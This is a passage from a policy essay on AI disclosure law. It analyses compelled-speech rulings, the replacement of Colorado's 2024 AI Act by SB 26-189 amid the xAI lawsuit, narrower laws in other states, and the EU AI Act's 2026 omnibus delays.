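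This practical problem could also become a legal one. Under intermediate scrutiny, a state has to show that a disclosure advances its purpose, and evidence that people use the information is one of the best ways to show this. California had studies on emissions reporting. Its defense of AB 2013 would be stronger if it could find buyers who used a summary to choose a model, or artists who used one to trace their work.

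### Which disclosures are safer

The rulings form a fairly consistent pattern, although most of them are preliminary:

| Disclosure | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of an AI system's training data | In force, appeal pending | Facts that help people compare products |
| A company's own emissions | In force | Facts about its operations |
| Emissions of suppliers and customers | Blocked | Other companies' conduct |
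| How a platform defines hate speech or disinformation | Blocked | Opinions on political questions |
| How a service might expose children to harmful content | Blocked | Opinions on what is harmful |
| How climate change may affect a business | Blocked | Forecasts and contested judgments |

In AI laws, the safest duties concern what a developer did or measured, such as the computing power it used, the tests it ran and the scores its model received. The selection rates in New York City's hiring audits also look fairly safe because they are numbers about a tool's results. A duty to assess whether a model is biased, or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, is more open to challenge because it calls for judgment, often using categories the state supplies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, contain elements of both kinds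 of duty.

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts, tie them to a product and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. This is sensible legal advice, but under such a law a developer could publish accurate scores on twenty tests without telling anyone whether it considers the model dangerous. For a new technology, the developer's informed judgment may be more valuable to readers than the scores.

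A legislature can partly avoid this trade-off by requiring companies to publish policies they already have. The *X Corp.* judges suggested that this kind of disclosure may count as commercial speech, since the state doesn't choose the topics or the wording. But a company with no written policy has nothing to publish, and one that dislikes scrutiny may write less down.

The pattern also comes mostly from one court, the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial courts in California and eight other western states. A challenge to New York's RAISE Act would go to the Second Circuit. The Supreme Court could change the legal tests that both circuits apply.

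## Colorado's AI Act and the narrower law that replaced it, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad law against discrimination by AI. SB 24-205, known as the Colorado AI Act, required companies to take care to prevent such discrimination and to disclose much about how they did so. Two years later, before anyone had enforced it, the legislature passed a replacement, SB 26-189, which drops the duty to prevent discrimination but keeps some of the disclosures. Comparing the two laws shows fairly directly which disclosures lawmakers will protect when they cut most of a law.

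### What the 2024 act required

The act covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in one. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined a substantial factor broadly, as an AI output that helps in making a decision and can change it. A lender's scoring software would count even if a loan officer made the final choice.

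The act's central duty required developers and "deployers", the companies that used their systems, to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". This meant unlawful treatment or impact that disfavors people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. The act applied regardless of intent (The Colorado Sun, 2024), so a lender could break it through carelessness.

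Most of the disclosures supported this duty. A company that produced the required documents was legally presumed to have used reasonable care, though the state attorney general could rebut that presumption with evidence. This gave companies a good reason to produce the documents and to have their lawyers write them.

Developers had to give deployers documents describing each system's training data, purpose and limitations, and how they had tested it for performance and discrimination. They also had to publish a summary of the high-risk systems they sold and how they managed the risk of discrimination. If a developer learned that a system had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every deployer it knew of.

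Deployers had to run a risk-management program, judged against a recognized standard such as NIST's. They had to assess each system's impact at least once a year, and again within 90 days of a substantial change. An assessment covered the system's purpose, data, performance, discrimination risks and monitoring. Deployers had to disclose it only if the attorney general demanded it, and the state's open-records law did not apply to it. They also had to publish a summary of their high-risk systems and report any discrimination within 90 days of discovering it. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the program, the assessments and the public summary under certain conditions.

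Companies had to notify the people affected before the decision. If it went against them, they were entitled to an explanation, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal. Companies also had to tell consumers when they were dealing with an AI system, unless this was obvious.

### How the act came apart

The bill went through the legislature in 28 days, a short time for a law of this scope. Its sponsors introduced it on April 10, 2024, and it passed on May 8, the last day of the session, by 41 votes to 22 in the House and 28 to 7 in the Senate (Colorado General Assembly, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). On May 7, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Governor Jared Polis to veto it, complaining that legislators had rushed the bill and had never analyzed which gaps in existing law it was supposed to fill.

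Polis, a Democrat, signed the act on May 17 "with reservations". Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* quotes his letter to legislators, in which he called the law a "complex compliance regime" and urged them to "significantly improve" it before it took effect in February 2026, more than twenty months later. He wanted industry to help fine-tune the text during that time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024).

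The first attempt to rewrite the act, SB 25-318, died in committee in May 2025. Legislators tried again in a special session that August but failed to agree, largely over how to divide legal responsibility between developers and deployers. They instead passed SB25B-004, which delayed the start from February 1 to June 30, 2026, according to a later update to Werner's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024). In October 2025 a working group took up the problem, and in March 2026 Polis released draft language. The draft would hold developers liable for discriminatory results when a deployer used a tool as designed, and deployers liable when they modified or misused it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

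xAI sued on April 9, 2026. It brought six constitutional claims against Attorney General Phil Weiser, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The company argued that building an AI model is an "expressive act" and that the law would force it to change its training data and instructions to fit the state's views, as JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports. It also called key terms vague and objected to the burden on companies outside Colorado, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

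The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24. The National Law Review describes this as the first federal move to invalidate a state AI law under President Trump's December 2025 order. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It said that any AI system will produce some disparities between groups, so a deployer afraid of liability would adjust its system by race or sex to eliminate them, and the state would in effect have compelled discrimination. It also objected to an exemption for uses of AI that "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

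The exemption was the act's most legally vulnerable provision because its text allowed what the rest of the act prohibited. The broader argument is weaker because the act required reasonable care only against *unlawful* treatment or impact, which is less than requiring equal results for every group. Still, a cautious company might well have aimed for equal results, and the department could worry Colorado officials without showing that the act explicitly required them.

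Both arguments were against the duty of care and the monitoring that came with it, which SB 26-189 removed. Neither argument has much to do with telling a loan applicant that software scored the application.

On April 27 a magistrate judge suspended enforcement, with the state's agreement. Weiser had little reason to resist, since a replacement was coming and he had earlier called the act problematic, according to JURIST. The legislature then passed SB 26-189 with broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, and Polis signed it on May 14. Robert Rodriguez, who had also sponsored the original act, was the lead Senate sponsor.

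It is hard to say how much the federal government influenced the replacement. The National Law Review attributes the effort partly to pressure from the Trump administration. But Governor Polis had asked for changes in 2024, the legislature had tried twice in 2025, and Polis's draft came out before xAI filed its complaint. The suit probably sped up a repeal that was already likely. The August 2025 delay mattered at least as much, because without it the act would have taken effect in February 2026, two months before the suit, and companies would have completed assessments under it.

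### The two laws, duty by duty

The replacement law covers "automated decision-making technology", which processes personal data to produce an output, such as a score or ranking, used in a decision about a person. The law applies when the output "materially influences" a consequential decision. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the output must be more than a trivial factor and must actually affect the result. The old act required only that the output be capable of affecting the result.

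| Duty | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers | None |
| Risk-management program | Deployers | None |
| Impact assessment | Yearly, and after substantial changes | None |
| Documents from developer to deployer | Uses, training data, limitations, tests for performance and discrimination | Uses, categories of training data, limitations, instructions, updates |
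| Public summary of systems and risks | Developers and deployers | None |
| Report of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Notice before a decision | Sent directly to the person where possible, with a description of the system | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Main reasons, the system's contribution, types and sources of data | The decision and the system's role, within 30 days; details of the system and data on request |
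| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes, but not of scores, predictions or opinions |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Notice that a consumer is dealing with AI | Most systems that interact with consumers | None, but a separate law covers chatbots |

The replacement law kept disclosures to affected people and to professional users, though it cut parts of them. It dropped the two duties that would have informed the public and the regulator. The attorney general can still investigate a company, but companies don't have to report problems they find.

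Of the transparency requirements the new law kept, it cut developer documentation the most. A deployer will still learn what a tool is for and when not to use it, but the developer no longer has to explain how it tested the tool for bias. A bank or an employer can ask for this explanation in a contract, but a small landlord who rents screening software by the month probably can't.

The loss of the public summaries is more puzzling, since they would have cost a company very little. However, they were tied to the duty of care. A company had to describe how it managed the risk of algorithmic discrimination, and once the law stopped requiring it to manage that risk, it had no required practice to describe. The summaries would also have required the kind of judgment that is hardest to defend in a compelled-speech case. The legislature could have kept a requirement to publish a simple list of systems,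 like the federal inventories, but did not.

The new law, SB 26-189, is firmer in a few respects. It sets a deadline for explaining an adverse decision, which the old law did not. It also voids contract clauses in which one company agrees to cover another's liability for the other's own discrimination, and Holland & Knight (2026) tells clients to check for such clauses immediately. In discrimination suits under existing law, courts must divide fault between developer and deployer according to each one's share. At least on paper, this settles the dispute that helped cause the 2025 talks to fail.

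The law covers nonprofits and has no exemption for small companies (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), but it makes large exceptions for some sectors. Most health-care providers and health plans need only give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, except in decisions about jobs or financial assistance. Insurers that follow the state's existing rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business.

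The chatbot law, HB 26-1263, also starts on January 1, 2027. It requires operators to tell users that they are talking to AI and to send the attorney general a yearly report, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The legislature created this report in the same session in which it dropped another report to the attorney general. The new report covers protections for children and people at risk of suicide, and few politicians want to be seen cutting safeguards for these groups.

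### A refused loan under each law

Suppose Maria applies to an online lender for a $10,000 loan. The lender's software gives her a score of 540, below the 600 the lender normally requires, and a loan officer confirms the refusal. The software used a monthly income of $2,800, but she earns $4,800.

Under the 2024 act, the lender would have told Maria before the decision that it was using a high-risk AI system, what the system was for and how to contact the company. After refusing her, it would have given her the main reasons, how much the score contributed, and the type and source of the data. She would have seen that income was a problem, corrected the figure and, if human review was technically feasible, appealed to a person.

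Under SB 26-189, the lender can post its notice as a link near the application form. Within 30 days of refusing the loan, it must describe the decision and the score's role in plain language and explain the applicant's rights. She has to ask to find out which product produced the score, who made it and where the data came from. She can correct her income but can't dispute the score of 540 itself. She can request a human review, and the reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and must not simply defer to the software. But the lender may decline if a review would not be commercially reasonable, an exception that could cover many small loans.

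Maria loses less than it appears from the table, because federal credit law already entitles her to the specific reasons for a refusal. SB 26-189 lets a lender meet Colorado's requirements by adding to its federal letter a few lines about the software and her rights. A rejected tenant or job applicant loses more from the deletion of "principal reasons" from Colorado's law, because federal law gives neither of them a general right to reasons.

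If Maria had gone to a bank, the new law might even have served her better than the 2024 act. The 2024 act treated a bank as fully compliant if its regulators examined it under guidance that was at least as strict as the act and required regular audits for discrimination. A qualifying bank would not have owed her any of the state disclosures. SB 26-189 has no such blanket exemption for banks.

Suppose instead that Maria's income was recorded correctly, and her score was low because the software underrates people from her neighborhood, most of whom are Black. Neither letter would show this, because the pattern only appears across thousands of applications. The 2024 act required the lender to check for it every year and report it if found. Under the new law Maria can still sue for discrimination, but she first has to suspect it, and her letter gives her little reason to.

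### What business, consumer groups and legislators wanted

Businesses objected to the 2024 act mainly because they could not tell how much care was enough. A developer may sell one tool to hundreds of companies without knowing what each does with it, yet it had to anticipate "reasonably foreseeable" risks. An honest impact assessment could also become evidence against the company that wrote it. These are serious objections to a duty of care, and they explain why companies might prefer notices, which a lawyer can check against a list. They are weaker objections to the requirements for public summaries and for test results given to deployers, which companies could have produced without guessing what a court would later call reasonable.

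Supporters of the original act said it would let people know when AI was used in key decisions about them, according to KYGO, a Denver radio station. The replacement, SB 26-189, still does this. Its Democratic sponsors presented its notices and rights as consumer protection in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. They could fairly say that a modest law in force protects more people than an ambitious one that a court has suspended.

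EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, links the repeal to the federal campaign against state AI laws. It notes that Polis had publicly supported the ten-year moratorium proposed in Congress, which Weiser opposed. In October 2026, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay asked for stronger rules to carry out the new law, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the hearing.

### The suit and the rules in late 2026

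SB 26-189 requires the attorney general to adopt rules on explanations, correction and human review by January 1, 2027. The legislature wanted the content of the explanations to vary by sector and left the details to the attorney general. The statement of purpose in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) lists the documents for deployers and the notices for consumers as the law's main obligations.

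Weiser's office published a draft on August 11. According to Byte Back (2026), it sets standards for when a tool "materially influences" a decision, what a person who is refused must be told, and what counts as a real human review. It would also extend duties to "midstream" developers, which come between the original developer and the deployer. The office released a revised draft on October 6 and a hearing followed on October 26. It appears not to have published a final version by late November.

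At the hearing, technology and banking groups complained about conflicts with existing laws and the short time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. Weiser's office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations," but Crenshaw replied that this promise isn't binding and leaves the key words undefined. The Chamber has a point, since the final text may arrive only days before it applies, and a company can't comply with a rule it hasn't seen. But Colorado has already postponed its AI duties twice, and twelve more months would give opponents another legislative session.

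The lawsuit may produce a delay anyway. The April order covers any replacement that the legislature passed in the same session, so it applies to SB 26-189. The attorney general cannot investigate or enforce the law over anything that happens up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI must file that request within 28 days of the final rules. If the rules came out on December 15, for example, xAI would have until January 12. If the court then ruled for the state on March 1, companies would risk enforcement only for violations after March 15.

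xAI had not filed as of November 16, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated its docket. xAI may decide not to file, because the new law drops most of what the company sued over, and EPIC thinks some or all of the claims may now be moot. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) still described enforcement as suspended in October.

SB 26-189 repeals the 2024 act only from January 1, 2027, and does not move its start date of June 30, 2026. On a literal reading, the old duties have therefore been law since the end of June. Nobody has enforced them, and according to Lowenstein Sandler, Weiser confirmed that he would not do so over the summer. Zweifel-Keegan calls the act "never implemented", which is accurate in practice for consumers, even though the act formally remains law until 2027.

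Enforcement of the new law will be light once it can begin, and New York City's hiring audits showed that light enforcement finds few violations. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, enough for two-fifths of a full-time position. It also required him to report his enforcement actions each January from 2028, but that requirement expires along with the 60-day rule, so the public can expect only two reports.

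### Is disclosure what remains elsewhere?

Four other states only partly support the general rule that Colorado might suggest: legislators who cut back an AI law remove the duties to act and keep the duties to disclose.

In 2024, Connecticut's Senate passed a bill with a duty of care much like Colorado's, but it died in the House after Governor Ned Lamont opposed it. The law Connecticut adopted in 2026 relies heavily on disclosure. Since October 1, employers that give the legally required warning of a mass layoff must also state whether the layoff involved AI, according to Mills. Unions and labor economists can clearly use that information, so organized groups may read these disclosures, which Colorado's notices lack. But employers judge for themselves whether AI was involved, and a company worried about its reputation will be tempted to say it wasn't.

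Texas narrowed its AI bill before passing it. A version from late 2024 would have imposed a duty of care and impact assessments on high-risk AI. The version that became law in June 2025, HB 149, dropped both but kept several prohibitions, including one on developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Its disclosure duties fall mainly on state agencies and health-care providers, which must tell people when they use AI. The law does not require private lenders or employers to tell applicants that they use it. Legislators found the prohibitions easier to pass than a notice requirement for ordinary companies, because almost no company would admit to the prohibited conduct.

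Utah narrowed its AI disclosure duties even though they were not paired with heavier ones. Its 2024 law required businesses to disclose their use of generative AI if a customer asked, and required licensed professionals, such as doctors and accountants, to disclose it unprompted. In 2025 the legislature limited the business duty to clear and unambiguous questions, and the professional duty to high-risk conversations, such as those that collect health or financial data and offer personal advice. It also protected companies from penalties if their AI identifies itself throughout a conversation. The changes spared people some pointless announcements, and the incentive for AI to identify itself may help customers more than the duty to answer, since few customers think to ask. Utah also added a separate disclosure law for mental-health chatbots that year.

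California's SB 942, signed in September 2024, is also a pure disclosure law. It requires large providers of generative AI to embed hidden markers in the images, video and audio their systems produce, to let users add a visible label, and to offer a free tool for detecting their own content. In October 2025, AB 853 delayed the start from January 1 to August 2, 2026, the date then set for similar duties in the EU. Colorado's delay gave opponents time to dismantle its law, but AB 853 also expanded California's, adding duties for large online platforms from 2027 and for makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028.

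## The European Union's AI Act and the delays of July 2026

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires more kinds of disclosure than any US law on AI. In July 2026, days before many of the Act's duties were due to start, the EU postponed the most detailed ones to December 2027 or August 2028. It deleted little, and the duties to tell people about chatbots and deepfakes began on time. The duties on general-purpose AI models also stayed in place.

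### Who has to disclose what

The Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring, education, policing or border control. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a toy or a medical device. The company that develops a system and sells it under its own name is the "provider". Organizations that use it are "deployers", as in Colorado's 2024 law.

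The provider of a high-risk system has to write technical documentation for regulators and for the bodies that certify some systems, but the public doesn't see it. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the changes in the text of the Act, the provider must describe how it tested the system and how it measured accuracy and possible discrimination, and must include test reports signed by the people responsible. It must also state how accurate the system is for the groups of people it is meant for.

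Deployers receive instructions that explain what the system is for and how to use it. They must tell people when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them. For most sensitive uses, the provider must also upload the instructions to an EU database, so a union could check what the maker of a hiring tool tells employers.

The database is meant to show the public which systems are on the market. Before selling a high-risk system for a sensitive use, the provider must register its purpose, a short description of its data and logic, and the countries where it is available. Public authorities must register their own use of such systems and summarize how it may affect people's fundamental rights. But entries on policing, migration and border control, some of the uses that may worry the public most, go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read.

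Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk, and it has exceptions for some police work. It contains four main duties:

- Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers of generative AI must mark the audio, images, video and text it produces so that software can detect them.
- Deployers must tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them into categories by their biometric data, such as their facial features.
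- Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

Marks and labels serve different purposes. If a campaign uses an image generator to fake a photo of a rival, the company behind the generator has to embed a mark that software can detect, and the campaign has to add a label that people can read. A dishonest campaign will leave out the label, but a platform that scans for marks could still identify the image as AI-generated if nobody has removed the mark.

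### From the Commission's proposal to the final text

The Commission proposed the delays on November 19, 2025, in a bill called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It argued that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were late, and that enforcing the high-risk duties without them would raise costs and slow innovation. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) estimated that the whole bill could save €297 million to €433 million.

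The Commission published no impact assessment because it considered the changes "technical in nature". That description fits some of the changes, but not a delay of up to 16 months or the removal of a class of systems from a public database. The Commission had consulted widely, and its last call for evidence drew 513 responses, but it had no estimate of what the people affected by these systems would lose.

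The Council adopted its negotiating position on March 13, 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), and Parliament adopted its own on March 26. Negotiators met the same day and settled most of the text by April 17, as the Council of the EU (2026) reported. They had hoped to finish in late April but still disagreed about which regulated products the Act should cover, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European digital-rights groups, describes heavy pressure from industry and the German government to take industrial AI out of the Act.

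The deal of May 7 removed machinery from the Act's main rules but kept the other product groups under them. Parliament approved it on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the Council followed on June 29. The EU published the law on July 24, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reported, and it took effect on July 27. Without it, the high-risk duties for sensitive uses would have started six days later, on August 2.

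The omnibus also made the Act stricter in one respect. It banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, effective December 2, 2026.

### What happened to each duty

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), as the omnibus is now formally called, set these dates:

| Disclosure duty | Original start | Commission's proposal | Final text |
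|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documents and instructions, sensitive uses | August 2, 2026 | When support is ready, December 2, 2027 at the latest | December 2, 2027 |
| Technical documents and instructions, regulated products | August 2, 2027 | When support is ready, August 2, 2028 at the latest | August 2, 2028 |
| Registration of high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | No separate change | No separate change, but in practice probably December 2, 2027 |
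| Registration of systems that providers judge not high-risk | August 2, 2026 | Delete | Kept with less detail, in practice probably from December 2, 2027 |
| Telling people about chatbots | August 2, 2026 | No change | August 2, 2026 |
| Telling people about emotion recognition and biometric sorting | August 2, 2026 | No change | August 2, 2026 |
| Marking AI content, new systems | August 2, 2026 | No change | August 2, 2026 |
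| Marking AI content, systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | February 2, 2027 | December 2, 2026 |
| Labeling deepfakes and some AI-written text | August 2, 2026 | No change | August 2, 2026 |

The registration dates are only probable because of how lawmakers drafted the delay. They postponed the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but registration is in the fifth, so the registration duties have formally applied since August 2026. But the rules that decide whether a system is high-risk are in the first section. Until those rules apply, it is hard to tell which systems a provider would have to register.

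Lawmakers also let companies with fewer than 750 employees and less than €150 million in yearly turnover use a simplified form for their technical documents, an option the Act had reserved for smaller firms. EDRi objects that a company of that size can still sell surveillance tools, and that size is a poor indicator of risk. EDRi is right about the risk, but the simplified form may still give regulators the information they need, depending on what the Commission leaves out.

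The disclosure duties for machinery move to the EU's machinery rules, where the Commission must add comparable requirements by August 2028. The Commission must also decide by August 2027 whether to relax any of the Act's duties for other products whose safety laws already protect people equally well. The duties it can relax include those on technical documents and instructions, so it could narrow them further without a new vote on the Act.

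Equality bodies and other agencies that protect fundamental rights can still get companies' documents, but must now request them through the market regulator, which has to respond without undue delay. An agency investigating a biased hiring tool will therefore depend on the regulator to act promptly, although the agency can still ask the company directly if other laws give it that power.

### Systems that providers exempt themselves

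Article 6(3) lets a provider decide that a system meant for a sensitive use is not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Software that converts job applications into a common format might qualify. The provider needs no permission, but it has to write down its reasoning before it sells the system. The 2024 Act also required the provider to register the system in the public database.

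The Commission wanted to delete this registration requirement, calling it a disproportionate burden for systems that pose no significant risk. A national authority could still have asked a provider for its written assessment but, as EDRi argued, would not necessarily have known which providers had exempted themselves.

Parliament and the Council both restored the duty to register these systems, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Civil-society groups had campaigned for this. The final regulation describes registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The Commission's argument depended on providers judging their own systems correctly, and the register is meant to let others check those judgments.

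Lawmakers removed from each entry the summary of why the provider considers the system exempt and the list of countries where it is available. Suppose a Spanish union wants to know whether employers use a screening tool that its maker has exempted. The entry still gives the tool's name, maker and purpose, its market status, and the legal condition the maker relies on. It no longer shows whether the tool is on sale in Spain or how the maker justifies the exemption. The union can't demand the full assessment, though a regulator can.

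These cuts save very little work, since a provider still has to write the assessment and presumably knows where it sells its product. They may instead help companies avoid disputes, because publishing their reasoning would give critics something to challenge.

Even so, the result differs from Colorado's, where legislators dropped all the public summaries. Organized groups were defending the European register before any entries were required. Regulators could also use the register, which may have mattered more to the national governments in the Council than the public's interest did.

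### Why fixed dates replaced the trigger

The Commission had proposed tying the start of the high-risk duties to its confirmation that enough standards or other guidance was available. The duties would have applied six months after the confirmation for sensitive uses and twelve months after it for regulated products. A confirmation on January 15, 2027, for example, would have required hiring tools to comply by July 15, 2027, and medical devices by January 15, 2028. Without a confirmation, the duties would have started on the latest dates in the table.

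A company would have had to plan for a start date that could move by several months, with as little as half a year's notice. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Ireland called fixed dates essential for legal certainty, and Denmark also supported them. Parliament also favored fixed dates, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

A trigger would also have given companies some control over the timing, because they help write the technical standards and some would have gained from finishing late. With a fixed date, a company that delays the work gets no extra time.

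But the fixed dates are the latest ones in the Commission's proposal, so companies got both certainty and the longest delay proposed. The duties can no longer start earlier, even if the standards are ready.

### Were missing standards a good reason to wait?

Standards matter because the Act states many of its requirements in general terms. For example, a provider must make its system suitably accurate, but the Act gives no figure. European standards bodies are supposed to fill in the details, and the law presumes that companies comply if they follow an official standard. Without one, each provider has to choose its own measures and hope that regulators agree. The resulting documents would also be hard to compare, a problem researchers found in New York City's hiring audits.

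The gap was most serious for biometric systems, such as face recognition. If no standard exists, the provider must have an outside body assess the system, but governments were late in approving these bodies. Some providers might have been legally required to get an assessment with nobody to carry it out, so enforcing the rule on them in August 2026 would have made little sense.

The case for delay is weaker for hiring, education and most other sensitive uses, because providers assess those systems themselves. It is weaker still for the simplest disclosures, because an employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell applicants that software is helping to choose among them. Lawmakers could have set a separate start date for such notices, as they did for marking AI content, but they postponed them with the other requirements.

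The institutions that cited the lack of preparation were partly to blame for it. National governments were responsible for setting up the missing authorities, and they also voted for the delay in the Council. EDRi argues that the EU should have provided guidance and staff instead of reopening the law. That would have been better in 2024, but by November 2025, with less than nine months left, it probably could not have produced a full set of standards in time. A shorter delay, or one limited to the duties that depend on standards, would have fit the stated reason better.

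The delay also exempts more products, possibly permanently. The high-risk duties don't apply to a system that was on the market before the start date unless its design changes significantly afterward. A single sale before that date is enough to let the provider keep selling the same model under the exemption. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 never has to write the technical documents unless it significantly changes the design, but if it waits until January 2028, it has to write them before the first sale.

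This gives companies a reason to release products before December 2027. The original Act had the same exemption, but the new date extends it to another 16 months of releases. Frequent software updates will limit the effect. But the provider will usually be the first to judge whether a change is significant, and outsiders may find that judgment hard to check. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

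### Will there be another delay?

EDRi warns that companies have learned to attack a law after it is adopted but before it takes effect. In February 2026, the industry group DIGITALEUROPE argued in *AI omnibus* (2026) that settling the dates would free lawmakers to "properly assess whether the AI Act works in practice" and where to improve it. Opponents and supporters of the delay thus both expected it to lead to further changes, but they disagree about whether those would be improvements.

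DIGITALEUROPE's request is reasonable in principle, since few laws of this size are right the first time. But lawmakers can't learn much about how the high-risk duties work in practice until someone has to follow them. If they revise the duties again before December 2027, they will have to rely mostly on companies' cost forecasts. Nobody will have used the documents the duties require, so few people will be able to describe what they would lose without them.

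The regulation offers only modest protection against a second delay. Lawmakers wrote that the Commission should have standards and guidance ready in time, partly "to avoid further delays", but they set no penalty if it doesn't. Denmark had asked for the guidance on high-risk duties at least six months before those duties apply. The Commission's template for monitoring systems after their sale isn't due until September 2, 2027, three months before the duties for sensitive uses begin.

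If the standards bodies are late again, the Commission can issue its own "common specifications", and companies that follow them get the same legal presumption. Whether it prepares them in the first half of 2027 will be a good early sign of whether it intends to keep the new dates.

The EU could also follow Colorado and replace the postponed duties before they start. Parliament and the Council agreed on the omnibus quickly as a deadline approached, and the vote in Parliament was lopsided. The EU's legislative procedure alone will not stop the same majority from postponing the high-risk duties again.

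### Article 50 since August 2, 2026

The duties on chatbots, emotion recognition and deepfakes have applied in full since August 2. The duty to mark AI-generated content took effect in two steps. An image generator released in September had to mark its images immediately, while one released in July had until December 2 to start. During those four months, the absence of a mark didn't show whether a person or an older AI system had made an image.

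Parliament and the Council cut this grace period from the Commission's proposed six months to four. The extra time was easier to justify than the delay for high-risk systems, because providers have to build marking into products that people already use. The period was also short enough that companies had to start work at once.

The duty to mark content has covered older systems for only a few days, so it is too early to judge compliance. A missing mark will never prove that a person made an image, because providers have to make their marks reliable only as far as is technically feasible, people can edit files, and images from before the deadline still circulate.

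Which authority enforces the rules depends on who made the system. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most others. If OpenAI failed to tell users that ChatGPT is an AI, the case would go to the AI Office. If a furniture shop built a chatbot on OpenAI's model and failed to tell customers it was an AI, a national authority would handle the case.

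The deepfake rule mostly binds the people and organizations that use AI, so its enforcement depends heavily on national authorities. Delays in setting up those authorities were one of the official reasons for postponing the high-risk duties, yet lawmakers let the deepfake duty start on time. In countries where the authority isn't ready, that duty may go mostly unenforced for now.

The European Union also changed how companies can show that they comply. The Commission is to encourage voluntary codes of practice on marking and labeling, and to assess whether following a code is enough to comply. It can no longer make such a code valid across the EU, but it can still impose common rules if it finds a code inadequate.

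Outsiders can check compliance with Article 50 far more easily than compliance with the high-risk duties. Researchers can open a hundred chatbots and count the notices, or generate a thousand images and scan them for marks. Only officials and certifiers will see the technical documents required by the high-risk duties. The AI Office must publish its decisions on violations, including the company's name and any penalty. If companies ignore Article 50, someone should be able to show it within about a year.

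Article 50 probably kept its dates because most of it costs little to comply with and doesn't depend on the missing standards. Support for action against deepfakes was also strong, as the new ban on sexual images showed. Large providers had to prepare to mark AI-generated content anyway, since California's similar law, SB 942, was due to take effect the same day.

### The wider omnibus and platform rankings

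On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed a second omnibus, which covers data, privacy and online platforms. It would repeal the Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019, including the rules that make online marketplaces and search engines disclose the main factors in how they rank businesses and why some factors count more than others. A hotel owner can use these disclosures to find out, for instance, whether paying a booking site a higher commission moves the hotel up the list.

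The Commission considers the 2019 rules largely redundant because the EU has since adopted broader laws on platforms. One of these, the Digital Services Act, already requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations. But it exempts small platforms from that duty, so a hotel on a small booking site could lose its right to an explanation. When EDRi published its paper in June 2026, the second omnibus was still under negotiation.

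## Model cards in US hospital software, from the 2023 rule to the 2026 repeal

The EU postponed its requirement for detailed documents on high-risk AI before any company had to produce them. The US model-card rule for hospital software began to apply in January 2025 and supplied similar information for almost two years. Hospitals can organize and lobby, so this rule should have been easier to defend than one that serves rejected job applicants. But in October 2026 the health department decided to remove the model cards, although most of the public comments opposed removing them.

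### Why hospitals need certified software

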